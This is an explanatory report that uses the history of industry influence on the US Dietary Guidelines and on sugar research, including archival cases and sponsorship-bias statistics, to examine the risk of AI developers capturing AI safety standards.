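# Preventing industry capture of AI safety standards: lessons from the history of dietary guidelines

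## How dietary advice and AI safety standards are made

The Dietary Guidelines for Americans are the US government's official nutrition advice. The Departments of Agriculture (USDA) and Health and Human Services (HHS) publish a new edition about every five years, after a committee of outside scientists has reviewed the research. Food companies and their trade groups, which have a large stake in that advice, have over several decades paid for nutrition studies, supplied members of the committee and lobbied over the final wording. Critics call the result regulatory capture, meaning that the industry's efforts have made official advice serve the industry at the public's expense. Some historians and officials dispute that account.

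AI safety standards are much newer than dietary advice. The term covers technical standards, codes of practice and laws, along with tests of how dangerous an AI model is. The companies that build advanced models (AI developers) help produce nearly all of these. Because the history of dietary advice is longer and better documented, it can help show where an industry gains influence over advice about its own products and what has limited that influence.

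### Five steps to a set of Dietary Guidelines

USDA has published dietary advice since 1894, and for most of that time the worry was that people ate too little. The concern shifted to excess in the 1970s, when a growing body of research linked too much saturated fat and sodium to heart disease and stroke, according to *The Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (Barry, 2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing. In February 1977 a Senate committee published *Dietary Goals for the United States*, whose advice included cutting fat from 40 to 30 per cent of calories. Food producers and some scientists objected, and that December the committee issued a revised version with softer advice on meat.

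In 1980 the two departments published a brochure with seven principles for a healthy diet, the first edition of the Dietary Guidelines. Complaints about the science continued, so Congress told the departments to bring in outside experts. Nine scientists reviewed the brochure, and the 1985 edition changed very little but met far less resistance. A 1990 law required a new edition at least every five years. The tenth came out on 7 January 2026. It promotes more protein, and Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Food Pyramid Guides MAHA Path for US Policy, Industry* (2026) reported that it turns the old food pyramid upside down.

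Dietary guidelines go through five steps before they reach a school canteen. The first, funding nutrition research, is outside the official procedure. The money may come from a government, a charity or a company that sells the food under study. The 1990 law, now part of the U.S. Code, requires the Guidelines to follow "the preponderance of the scientific and medical knowledge" of the day. That preponderance depends on which studies exist, so funders have some influence over the outcome years before any committee meets.

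The secretaries of the two departments then appoint the committee. They invite public nominations, screen the candidates for conflicts of interest and agree on a list, which had 20 people for both the 2020 and 2025 committees. The committee exists at the secretaries' discretion, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), although a general law on federal advisory committees requires them to plan for a fair balance of members. Until the 2015 edition, the members chose their own questions with some input from the departments. Since then, the departments have chosen the topics before looking for members with matching expertise.

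The third step is to review the evidence. Early committees relied on what their members already knew and on their own searches of the literature. Every committee since 2010 has used systematic reviews prepared by a specialist team at USDA, which summarise all the studies on a question under rules fixed in advance. The committee adds analyses of what Americans eat and models of whole diets. The full committee meets in public, but its subcommittees, which do much of the work, generally do not.

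The committee's report is only advice. Department staff draft the Guidelines using the report and public comments. Federal scientists and then outside reviewers check the draft before it goes through the departments' political offices to the two secretaries for final approval. The secretaries may leave out the committee's recommendations, and have sometimes done so.

The fifth step is application, when federal programmes turn the text into menus and labels.

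### What the advice controls

The Guidelines place no duty on private citizens. They lack the force of law, as National Law Review's *What's on the Menu?* (2026) explains, but they influence what the government buys, how companies label food and what lawyers argue in consumer lawsuits. The 1990 law requires every federal agency to promote them in its food, nutrition and health programmes. Before an agency publishes its own dietary advice, it must send the text to the two secretaries, who have sixty days to check it against the Guidelines.

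School meals are the most closely tied to the Guidelines, because a separate statute requires federally funded meals to reflect the latest edition. The school lunch programme alone feeds around thirty million children a day, according to the law-review note *Take It with a Grain (or More) of Salt*, which argues that the food industry has far too much influence over the Guidelines. Story and Rimm, two former committee members who defend the process, count 16 federal nutrition programmes that depend on the Guidelines and say these programmes reach one in four Americans.

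A committee's recommendation can affect more than the guidelines themselves. The 2015 committee proposed limiting added sugar to 10 per cent of a person's calories. The departments accepted that limit, and the Food and Drug Administration used it to set the daily reference value on the Nutrition Facts label at about 50 grams for a 2,000-calorie diet.

However, the advice does not change school menus by itself. After the January 2026 edition, USDA sent a memo, reproduced by the National CACFP Association, telling the organisations that run its meal programmes to follow the existing requirements until it had finished a new rule. On 2 December 2026 USDA proposed new school-meal rules, with more protein, less added sugar and no deep-frying. The public would have 30 days to comment (ABC News, *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules*, 2026). USDA's central estimate of the cost was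 $7.9 billion over five years, for programmes that serve more than nine billion meals a year (James, *RFK Jr.'s school lunch overhaul could leave families facing higher costs*, 2026).

The meal rules therefore go through a formal procedure with more legal safeguards than the advice behind them has. In 2011 a federal court in Washington held that the Guidelines were not the kind of agency action that judges can review. In 2016 a court in California rejected a second challenge, over industry influence on the committee, because the law gave no standard for deciding when influence is "inappropriate". After these rulings, critics who think industry influenced the text have to make their case outside the courts.

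### The AI counterpart of each step

AI has no single document like the Dietary Guidelines, but each of the five steps has a recognisable equivalent.

| Step | Dietary advice | AI safety standards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Governments, charities and food companies fund nutrition studies | Governments, charities and AI developers fund safety research and AI evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) |
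| Committee | Two secretaries appoint outside experts | Standards bodies assemble committees; the European Commission appoints experts to lead the drafting of a code |
| Evidence | The committee works through systematic reviews and diet models | Standards committees, government institutes and outside evaluators each weigh test results, with no shared procedure |
| Text | Department staff write it and the secretaries approve it | Legislatures write laws, standards committees write standards, and developers write voluntary commitments |
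| Application | Meal programmes and food labels follow the text | Developers apply the rules to their own models; regulators and outside evaluators check some of the results |

Three bodies and one code of practice come up repeatedly on the AI side. JTC 21 is a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, and its members include company staff, academics and others. It writes harmonised standards for the EU AI Act. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. ISO/IEC SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the two main worldwide standards organisations, and national standards bodies hold the votes. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute from 2023 to 2025, tests models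 and works with developers. Independent experts drafted the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties.

The table overstates how similar the two processes are. In nutrition, an expert committee advises and officials write the guidelines, so a reader can compare the committee's report with the final text. In a standards committee, the same people weigh the evidence and draft the standard, so there is no separate expert report to compare it with. Access to evidence also differs. Nutrition researchers can buy and study any food on the market, but outside evaluators can examine an unreleased model only if its developer allows it.

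### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler developed the modern theory of regulatory capture in 1971, when he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In the classic account, established firms welcome strict rules because they keep newcomers out. Later work widened the theory. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the theory and the evidence, mostly on utilities, and covered other routes to influence, including the movement of staff between regulator and industry, lobbying with information, and outright pressure. According to *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, his broad definition of regulation includes every form of state intervention in the economy. The broad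 definition matters here because dietary advice regulates nobody in the narrow sense.

Carpenter and Moss (2013), a political scientist and a historian of economic policy, wanted a stricter test. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, summarised their definition of capture as the process or result of regulation moving consistently away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Because the movement must be consistent, one concession to a trade group would not be enough. People disagree about what the public interest is, so Carpenter suggests taking it from the statutes that elected legislators have passed. Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the rules still do some good, though less than they should.

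On this account, proving capture requires a statement of the public interest that does not come from the accuser, a repeated drift away from it in the industry's favour, and evidence that the industry's own actions caused the drift. Causation is the hardest to prove, because officials may also water down advice when the evidence is thin, or when they hold political views that happen to suit the industry. Carpenter and Moss complained that most accusations of capture make no real effort to establish cause. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, The New Rambler's review of their book, discusses this complaint. The statute governing the Dietary Guidelines at least sets a standard, the preponderance of current knowledge, while AI policy in the United States has nothing so definite.

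A conflict of interest is a financial or other tie that could bias a person's judgement on the matter at hand, whether or not it does. It is different from capture and much easier to show. A committee whose members have many such ties might still give sound advice. Lobbying might also remove a committee's advice at a later stage, even if no member had a conflict.

Taking part is not the same as capture. The public submitted more than 1,400 comments on the scientific questions for the 2025 committee, and a dairy association that submits one is doing what a heart charity does. Regulators often need the industry's technical knowledge, and in AI they need it badly. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that influence becomes capture only when it produces a policy that harms the public interest.

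### An early study of influence on US AI policy

Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies try to influence American policy on general-purpose models. The first author held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Three interviews were with EU organisations and one was with a British organisation. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI policy.

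Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. This means steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for example by warning that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or by publishing a company safety policy that then becomes the starting point for law. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and the paper supplements these interviews with outside figures, including a count showing that industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023. Academic capture came up in ten, chiefly through research funding and access to computing power. Information management, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, came up in nine. Capture through the prestige of technical experts and executives came up in seven, as did media capture. Donations and gifts came up as an important channel at the time in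 only four.

These counts show how many interviews raised each channel, not how well the channel worked. The sample was small and not random, and the ready-made table may have prompted some answers. Still, people from very different institutions raised agenda-setting more often than money, which is useful to know because a conflict-of-interest form would not catch agenda-setting.

Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and the paper warns against claiming that it was. They would have struggled to agree on a test for capture, because they named 14 different goals for AI regulation in the public interest, and only preventing harm had wide support. Most feared that industry would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them was not yet concerned about this because developers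 still had to make money from their products, a reason that reflects conditions in early 2024.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written specially for AI will end up serving the biggest technology firms, which have the most to gain from shaping them, a risk those interviewees played down. He thinks courts should rely instead on general law about harm, fraud and contract. His argument draws on economic theory and the history of earlier technologies. The interviews cannot settle whether he is right, because they took place when no general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. Both accounts could be right about different companies. A large developer may prefer no rules and, failing that, rules that copy what it already does.

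A few interviewees also spoke about private bodies that do part of a regulator's job. They said industry has more money and staff for standards work than civil society groups have, and one suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing that work. Others worried that auditors of AI systems lack independence, or that they absorb the industry's outlook at events where both speak. The interviewees gave little detail, but their remarks concern the part of AI governance that most resembles the dietary advisory committee.

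## How the sugar industry steered research

Food companies rarely let outsiders read their letters to the scientists they pay, but researchers found some of the sugar industry's without its help. In 2010 Cristin Kearns, a dentist who later researched the industry at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), searched Google for "archives" and the name of a sugar trade body. She found the papers of Roger Adams, a University of Illinois chemist who advised the Sugar Research Foundation from 1959 until he died in 1971. The cane and beet sugar industry had set up the foundation in 1943 to fund research, and it became the International Sugar Research Foundation in 1968. Adams had kept 319 of its documents, totaling 1,551 pages. Kearns and her colleagues later added the letters of D. Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who took the foundation's money.

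They used these files to reconstruct the foundation's role in a government research programme, a review article in a leading medical journal and an experiment on rats.

### Choosing the question: the National Caries Program

In 1966 the National Institute of Dental Research, part of the US National Institutes of Health, began planning a programme to wipe out tooth decay within a decade. This threatened the sugar industry, because researchers had found that one species of mouth bacteria turns sucrose (table sugar) into a sticky substance that holds the bacteria to the tooth. In 1967 the institute's advisory council chose three lines of work: weakening the bacteria, delivering fluoride and changing what people ate. Robert Stephan, a scientist at the institute, was already working on an animal test that could rank everyday foods by how much decay they caused.

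The foundation did not deny that sugar damaged teeth. In its 1950 annual report, it described the aim of its dental research as controlling decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". Between 1967 and 1970 it contributed $12,000 to a British project funded mainly by chocolate and confectionery makers. The project aimed to develop a vaccine against decay and an enzyme to break up dental plaque, either of which would have let people keep eating sugar.

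According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015), the foundation moved its headquarters in 1968 from New York to Bethesda, Maryland, near the National Institutes of Health. Its new president, Philip Ross, had run the dental institute's research grants section. In October 1969 the institute's steering committee met to choose the programme's priorities, and in the same month Ross convened his own panel on those priorities. Eight of the nine committee members sat on it. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had done the bacterial research that singled out sucrose. Ross's panel recommended a study of which carbohydrate foods cause decay, but the foundation left that study out of its list of main approaches. Late in 1969 the foundation sent the institute a report on research priorities.

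The institute published its call for research contracts in 1971. Kearns and her co-authors compared it line by line with the foundation's report and found that 78 per cent of the report had gone into the call. Of the call's 274 lines on research priorities, 110 (40 per cent) copied the report or paraphrased it closely, and about a third of those were word for word.

The call did not ask for a standard test of which foods cause tooth decay. Yet the institute had held a workshop on diet in March 1970, where a committee member, Basil Bibby, reviewed twelve possible methods and nobody argued against developing such a test.

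Most of the favoured ideas failed. By 1976 human trials of enzyme mouth rinses had not reproduced the results seen in animals, and in 1978 the institute stopped its trials of phosphates added to food. Fluoride treatments and sealants did work. A 1980 survey found over 30 per cent less dental disease in children than in the early 1970s, but 64 per cent of children still had some decay. Bibby wrote in 1990 that the institute had approved only "one or two small research grants" on how foods cause decay, so no American group had enough money to study it properly. This lack of research mattered in 1978, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising decay-causing products to children. Industry lobbying was a major reason the proposal failed, but the lack of an agreed test for which products cause decay also counted against it.

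The copied text is very strong historical evidence, but it is less clear that the foundation changed anyone's mind. The institute had already studied plaque enzymes and vaccines earlier in the 1960s. In September 1969, before the foundation sent its report, the institute's scientific director told a foundation symposium that removing sucrose from the diet would eliminate decay but was "not practical as a public health measure". Kearns and colleagues say it is not clear why the institute took that view. The 78 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because the foundation had consulted eight of the institute's own committee members before writing its report, and may have repeated some of their opinions. The two sides probably already agreed on most things, and the foundation supplied convenient wording that left out the one item it had most reason to fear. Kearns and colleagues had only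 one adviser's files to work from and could not interview anyone who took part.

### Commissioning the review: Project 226

Heart disease mattered more to the sugar industry commercially than tooth decay. As early as 1954, a sugar trade organisation recognised that Americans would eat over a third more sucrose per head if they switched to low-fat diets, according to *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016), UCSF's press release on the research. In 1965, after a burst of press coverage linking sugar to heart disease, the foundation commissioned a literature review called Project 226, its first project on heart disease. Harvard nutrition researchers Hegsted, Robert McGandy and Fredrick Stare, who chaired the department, wrote the review.

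*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) found that the Sugar Research Foundation paid about $48,900 in 2016 dollars for a literature review, set its objective, contributed articles to include and received drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in two parts in 1967. The review thanked the Nutrition Foundation, which food companies funded, but did not mention the sugar money, as Nestle (2016) points out in *Food Industry Funding of Nutrition Research*, a commentary published alongside the Kearns paper.

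The review concluded that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent coronary heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. By UCSF's account, the authors harshly criticized studies that implicated sugar and passed over the weaknesses of studies that implicated fat. They also treated blood cholesterol as the only risk factor that mattered, which helped sugar because its suspected effect was mainly on triglycerides, another kind of fat in the blood. Yet the review's own data on 14 countries showed deaths rising with the sugar supply as well as with saturated fat.

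Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz found no direct proof that the industry wrote or altered the manuscript, but they showed that the foundation had a conclusion in mind, chose authors likely to reach it and saw the text before publication. Nestle, a nutritionist at New York University and a long-standing critic of the food industry, thought the authors knew what the funder expected and produced it. She added that nobody knows whether they did so deliberately, unconsciously or because they believed fat was the greater danger.

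The Sugar Association, the industry's US trade group, conceded in 2016 that the foundation should have been more open but said disclosure was not the norm at the time, according to MPR News' *50 years ago, sugar industry quietly paid scientists* (2016).

The industry used a similar approach in the 1970s, this time with regulators clearly in mind. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was sponsoring two reviews that would consider sugar's safety. *In defense of sugar* (Kearns, Glantz and Apollonio, 2019) examines the campaign entry that won the Sugar Association a public relations prize in 1976. Stare had led a literature survey for the campaign. The association had also "fostered" an advisory council of six doctors and two dentists, which it called independent, and asked it to write a series of papers, which a nutrition journal published as "Sugar in the Diet of Man". The association gave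 out 25,000 reprints. In the entry, it also cited two official statements supporting sugar and said they made legal restrictions unlikely in the coming years. Prize applicants naturally claim success, so the entry is weak evidence that the campaign worked. It is much better evidence that the association saw review articles as a public relations tool.

### Stopping a study: Project 259

The 1967 review had argued that animal experiments were of little use for judging whether sugar harms the heart, but the foundation then began paying for one. Between June 1968 and September 1970, it gave W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham in England $29,304 for Project 259, a study of whether gut bacteria explained why sugar and starch affected blood fats differently.

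Pover raised rats in sterile isolators, so that they carried no bacteria, and fed some of them a high-sugar diet. He planned to expose the same animals to bacteria afterward and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides were low in the first stage and high in the second, the bacteria would have to be involved in turning sugar into blood fat.

Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies*, reconstructed the results from the foundation's internal reports. Compared with rats on a basic cereal diet, sugar-fed rats in preliminary work had less of a substance in their urine that blocks beta-glucuronidase, an enzyme other scientists had linked to bladder cancer. The foundation's 1969 report called this difference in urine "one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference" between rats fed sucrose and rats fed starch. In August 1970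 Pover reported on the first stage of the main experiment. Triglycerides had fallen sharply in the germ-free rats on sugar, with no overlap between their readings and those of the rats on the basic diet. He needed about 18 more weeks for the second stage.

Pover's grant ended in September, about three months before he could finish the work. On 10 September John Hickson, the foundation's head of research, rated each project for industry executives by how much useful information it had produced, and he rated the value of Project 259 as "nil". The foundation did not approve the 12 extra weeks of funding. Pover hoped to find the money elsewhere, but the researchers could find no published results.

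The industry disputes this account. The Sugar Association said the study ended because it was late, over budget and affected by the foundation's reorganisation, not because of its findings. In PBS's *Sugar industry withheld possible evidence of cancer link 50 years ago*, the association's president, Courtney Gaine, said that the British Nutrition Foundation had taken the project over and that she did not know why it was never completed. Glantz answered that delays are a normal part of research.

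Some of the association's explanation fits the documents. Pover had waited a long time for equipment, and a year into the grant he had run only preliminary experiments. The reorganisation is a less convincing reason because it took formal effect in July 1968, a month after the grant began, and the foundation extended Pover's funding afterwards. However, Hickson's assessment was still part of the changeover.

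The threat these results posed to the sugar industry is also easy to overstate. Kearns and colleagues argue that publication would probably have brought sugar under scrutiny as a possible carcinogen. A 1958 law let the FDA withdraw its presumption of safety from any food that caused cancer in animals, and in October 1969 the agency did so for cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, after rats developed bladder tumours. But Pover had found a difference in an enzyme inhibitor, which is much weaker evidence of cancer than a tumour, and the foundation's report gave no data. The triglyceride result was not yet embarrassing for the industry either, because the germ-free rats' levels had gone down. The second stage could have hurt the industry if levels then rose.

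The documents show that the foundation stopped paying shortly before a result that might have been unwelcome, and that it knew Pover had no other funder lined up. Its motive is an inference from the timing. The researchers call it "plausible" that the foundation expected its decision to prevent publication, and they acknowledge that Pover may have finished the work and found the results unpublishable. Whatever the motive, a funder that can end a study early doesn't need a contract limiting publication, like those some AI developers have with outside evaluators.

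### The historians' reply

In February 2018 David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, historians of public health at Columbia University and the City University of New York, published "Was there ever really a 'sugar conspiracy'?" in *Science*. Nestle had called the Harvard documents a smoking gun. Johns and Oppenheimer replied that there was no smoking gun and no conspiracy, or at least none they could identify. They were not defending the sugar industry, and Johns said that neither of them had taken its money (Johns 2023, the archived text of a 2018 public question session, in *Science AMA Series*).

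Their main objection, set out in Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*, was about the order of events. By the mid-1960s Hegsted's group had just finished a study, paid for by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat from foods such as butter raised people's cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The findings dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry heard about them and then paid the group to review the literature and expand on its theories. On this account, the foundation paid scientists who already held a convenient view to publish it again, at length, in a prominent place. The group had also just shown that it would publish findings its sponsor disliked.

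They also argued that Kearns and her colleagues had judged the 1960s by later standards. Journals did not then require authors to disclose funding. Scientists on both sides of the argument over fat and sugar took money from food companies, and the National Dairy Council had paid for key studies behind the case against fat. That case also had support from well outside Harvard, including the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town. The American Heart Association had already told Americans to limit saturated fat, while the sugar theory "had barely gotten off the ground". Review articles then normally mixed published findings with the authors' opinions, which is partly why medicine later turned to systematic reviews.

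Kearns and three colleagues answered in a letter that May, *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018). They said that the historians had criticised news stories and press releases instead of their papers, and that they had never concluded that the 1967 review "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy". They had found that the review applied a double standard to the evidence on sugar and fat, and they argued that Hegsted's earlier beliefs had no bearing on this. This is a fair, if limited, point, since a sincere scientist can still write a lopsided review.

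The historians disagreed that only journalists had made the larger claim. They quoted the researchers' own interviews, including a remark that the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". In Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, Glantz said that the review had delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease for decades. Even in the abstract of their 2016 paper, the researchers wrote that the industry's research programme "successfully cast doubt about the hazards of sucrose", which is a claim about its effect.

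The historians also said that nobody had shown the sugar money changed the review's conclusions. Kearns and her colleagues did not answer this objection in their letter, and it is hard to see what document could answer it.

Newer archival research raises some doubt about how independent the Harvard group and the fat theory were of the sugar industry. Neurath (2025), in *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, says that the industry began funding both Stare and Ancel Keys, a leading proponent of the fat theory, in 1944. If so, industry money reached some of the theory's most prominent supporters two decades before Project 226. Neurath's paper is an argument against putting fluoride in drinking water, so its account of the industry's motives needs some caution, and a grant in 1944 does not show that either man changed his findings to suit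 the donor. Neurath also reports that by 1990 researchers had identified 17 sugar companies and organisations among the donors to Stare and his department, along with 145 food, chemical and drug companies. With so many sponsors, it is difficult to say what influence any one of them had.

### Did sugar money cause the low-fat advice?

If the foundation's money changed national policy, it most likely did so through Hegsted, who later helped draft the 1977 *Dietary Goals for the United States*. But *Don't scapegoat Big Sugar*, a 2016 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, points out that he had blamed fat for heart disease in numerous articles before he took any sugar money, so he would probably have brought the same view to Washington without Project 226.

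Another reason for doubt is that the evidence against sugar was weak at the time. Temple (2018) reviewed fifty years of research in *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease*. In the 1970s nobody had established how sugar might cause heart disease. Sugar had only a weak effect on blood cholesterol, and studies that followed large groups of people over time found no clear link. Temple thinks this is why the sugar theory failed to catch on, and that the industry's payments were "probably a minor" factor. This is a concession, because Temple had argued years earlier that the evidence pointed to refined carbohydrates more than to saturated fat.

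Evidence against sugar has grown since the 1967 review. Temple cites a pooled analysis in which each extra daily serving of a sugary drink was associated with a 22 per cent higher risk of heart attack, while saturated fat now looks like a fairly minor cause of heart disease. This makes the review look worse than it did at the time, but its main recommendation, to replace saturated with polyunsaturated fat, has held up better than its treatment of sugar. Most expert bodies still hold that this replacement lowers the risk of heart disease, although some researchers dispute it. Critics now blame the review for different advice, which led millions of people to eat less fat and more refined carbohydrate. In Temple's account, that change did nothing to prevent heart disease.

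Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry's own actions caused a lasting drift in policy. The heart disease case does not meet it, because Kearns and her colleagues show neither that the people who wrote the dietary advice relied on the Harvard review nor that the argument against fat would have lost without it. The dental case comes closer, because the industry's words ended up in a government document and the missing food test later hampered regulators. But the institute may already have been moving toward the same policy.

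The remaining claim is smaller but still serious. A trade body set the aim of a review in a leading medical journal and supplied some of its source material. It also wrote much of the text that a government institute used to tell dentists what to study. It could do both without falsifying any data. Three cases from one industry's files cannot show how often industry money changes results, which would take statistics on many studies.

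### What an outside reader would have seen

A dentist who read the institute's call in 1971 would have seen a list of priorities from a government body that had consulted academics and federal scientists. The foundation had no official place on the task force, so the dentist would have had little reason to look for its influence. The best clue was that the list did not include a test for harmful foods, which only someone who knew about the 1970 workshop would have noticed.

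The 1967 review appeared to be the considered opinion of three Harvard professors, with an acknowledgement to a nutrition charity. A careful reader could have checked the cited studies and found that the professors had judged some more strictly than others, but could not have found out who had asked for the review or why. A disclosure statement would have helped, though it probably would not have mentioned that the sponsor had supplied articles and read drafts.

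No paper on Project 259 was published. The foundation's 1974 catalogue of its past research summed up the rat results in one sentence and listed no publications. Even a careful systematic review of sugar and blood fats would have missed the experiment, because reviewers can only search for published studies.

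## Whether industry funding changes findings

The sugar industry's files cover a handful of projects, but figures for the whole field are also available. According to *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*, 13.4 per cent of articles in leading nutrition journals in 2018 reported food-industry involvement, and 55.6 per cent of those had findings that favoured the industry. The second figure means little on its own, since studies with no industry involvement might favour the industry just as often.

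To compare the findings of industry-funded studies with those of other studies, researchers gather the studies on one question. Some team members grade the conclusions while others record who paid, and neither group sees the other's work. If the conclusions tend to favour whoever paid for the studies, researchers call the pattern sponsorship bias.

### Drinks

Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, collected 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk from 1999 to 2003. Two of the researchers graded each conclusion as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the drink, using text with names and funders removed. Only 111 articles declared their funding. The main comparison was between 24 articles funded entirely by industry and 52 with no industry funding. Leaving out neutral conclusions, the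 odds of a favourable one were 7.61 times as high in the industry group. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 1.27 to 45.73. It excludes 1, which would mean no difference, but it is so wide that the true difference could be slight or very large.

The result was clearer among the trials. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007), a commentary on the study, reports that none of the 16 trials funded only by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19.

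Systematic reviews ought to be harder to sway, because their authors have to say how they searched. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, looked at 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and for children, so there were 18 conclusions. Six came from reviews with ties to food companies and 12 from reviews without. The calculation is short:

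- With ties, 5 of 6 conclusions found no clear link to weight gain: 5 ÷ 6 = 83.3 per cent.
- Without ties, 2 of 12 found no clear link: 2 ÷ 12 = 16.7 per cent.
- The ratio of the two shares is 83.3 ÷ 16.7 = 5.0.

Reviews with industry ties were five times as likely to find no clear link, with a confidence interval of 1.29 to 19.34. Adjusting for the year and the journal's standing barely changed the ratio. But the counts were so small that if the team had counted the split review only once, the ratio would have been 4.6 or 9.2, depending on which conclusion they kept.

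The same counts also give an odds ratio of 25, which sounds much more alarming. Odds compare yes with no within each group, and the odds of finding no clear link were 5 to 1 with industry ties and 2 to 10 without. Reading the ratio of those odds as "25 times as likely" is a serious mistake, and some papers on sponsorship make it an easy one to make.

A difference in findings between industry-linked and independent reviews does not show which group is wrong. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues accept that prejudice or selective publication could also distort independent work. They blame the industry-linked reviews mainly because the best later evidence, including two large trials in children, supports a link between sugary drinks and weight gain.

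Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks show a similar gap. Authors with industry ties reached favourable conclusions about weight in 18 of 22 reviews, compared with one of nine for authors without such ties, a ratio of 7.36 (confidence interval 1.15 to 47.22). These counts come from Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero's *Correction* (2020), which fixed a misprint of "4/9" in the original paper.

### Meat

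Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) made by far the largest of these counts in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, which covered 500 studies of meat and health published between 2014 and 2023. In 78 of them, the authors declared meat industry funding, affiliations or conflicts of interest. Trade bodies supplied nearly all the money, and none came from individual meat companies. Conclusions favoured meat in 54 of those 78 studies (69 per cent), compared with 28 of the 323 with no industry ties (9 per cent). Whether the other 99 had ties was unclear.

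Going by those shares, the industry-linked studies were eight times as likely to favour meat. The paper's summary is "16 times more likely", but that figure is an odds ratio of 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8), adjusted for study design and quality.

The team did not adjust for what each study was about, which matters more than the choice of ratio. They counted a conclusion as favourable if it reported a health benefit, no sign of an expected harm, or better nutritional value. A trial showing that beef supplies iron and a long-term study linking beef to bowel cancer could both be correct. If the industry mostly funds trials like the first, its studies will look favourable even if nobody distorts the results.

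*Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest* (López-Moreno, Fresán and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by keeping to one subject, the effect of unprocessed red meat on risk factors for heart disease. Of 44 clinical trials, 29 had links to the red meat industry. Six of those reported favourable results, 23 neutral and none unfavourable. Of the 15 independent trials, 11 reported unfavourable results, four neutral and none favourable. Trials with industry links were therefore 3.75 times (1.62 to 8.67) as likely as independent trials to report a neutral or favourable result. The abstract calls this figure an odds ratio, but it is the ratio of the two shares, 100 per cent to 26.7 per cent.

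The studies are easier to compare if every result is a ratio of shares.

| Count | Conclusions that suited the industry | With industry ties | Without | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser and colleagues, trials only | Favourable or neutral | 16 of 16 | 12 of 19 | 1.6 |
| Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues | No clear link to weight gain | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 5.0 |
| Mandrioli and colleagues | Favourable | 18 of 22 | 1 of 9 | 7.4 |
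| López-Moreno and colleagues | Favourable or neutral | 29 of 29 | 4 of 15 | 3.8 |
| Teimouri and colleagues | Favourable | 54 of 78 | 28 of 323 | 8.0 |

### The weaker pooled result

Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, searched for all comparisons of industry-funded and other nutrition studies published up to October 2015. They could combine eight, covering 340 studies, and found that industry-funded studies were only 1.31 times as likely as the others to reach conclusions favorable to industry. The confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.72, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. They wrote that their findings "suggest but do not establish" a link between funding and conclusions.

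The eight reports include the drinks counts by Lesser's and Bes-Rastrollo's teams, so this is not separate evidence. The effect shrank further in two checks in the full paper, which is reprinted in Chartres's doctoral thesis, *Reducing Bias in Public Health Guidelines* (2019). Without the two reports that combined authors' conflicts of interest with funding, the ratio was 1.20 (0.93 to 1.54). Without the two that looked only at reviews, it was 1.11 (0.92 to 1.34), so a good part of the effect came from literature reviews rather than experiments.

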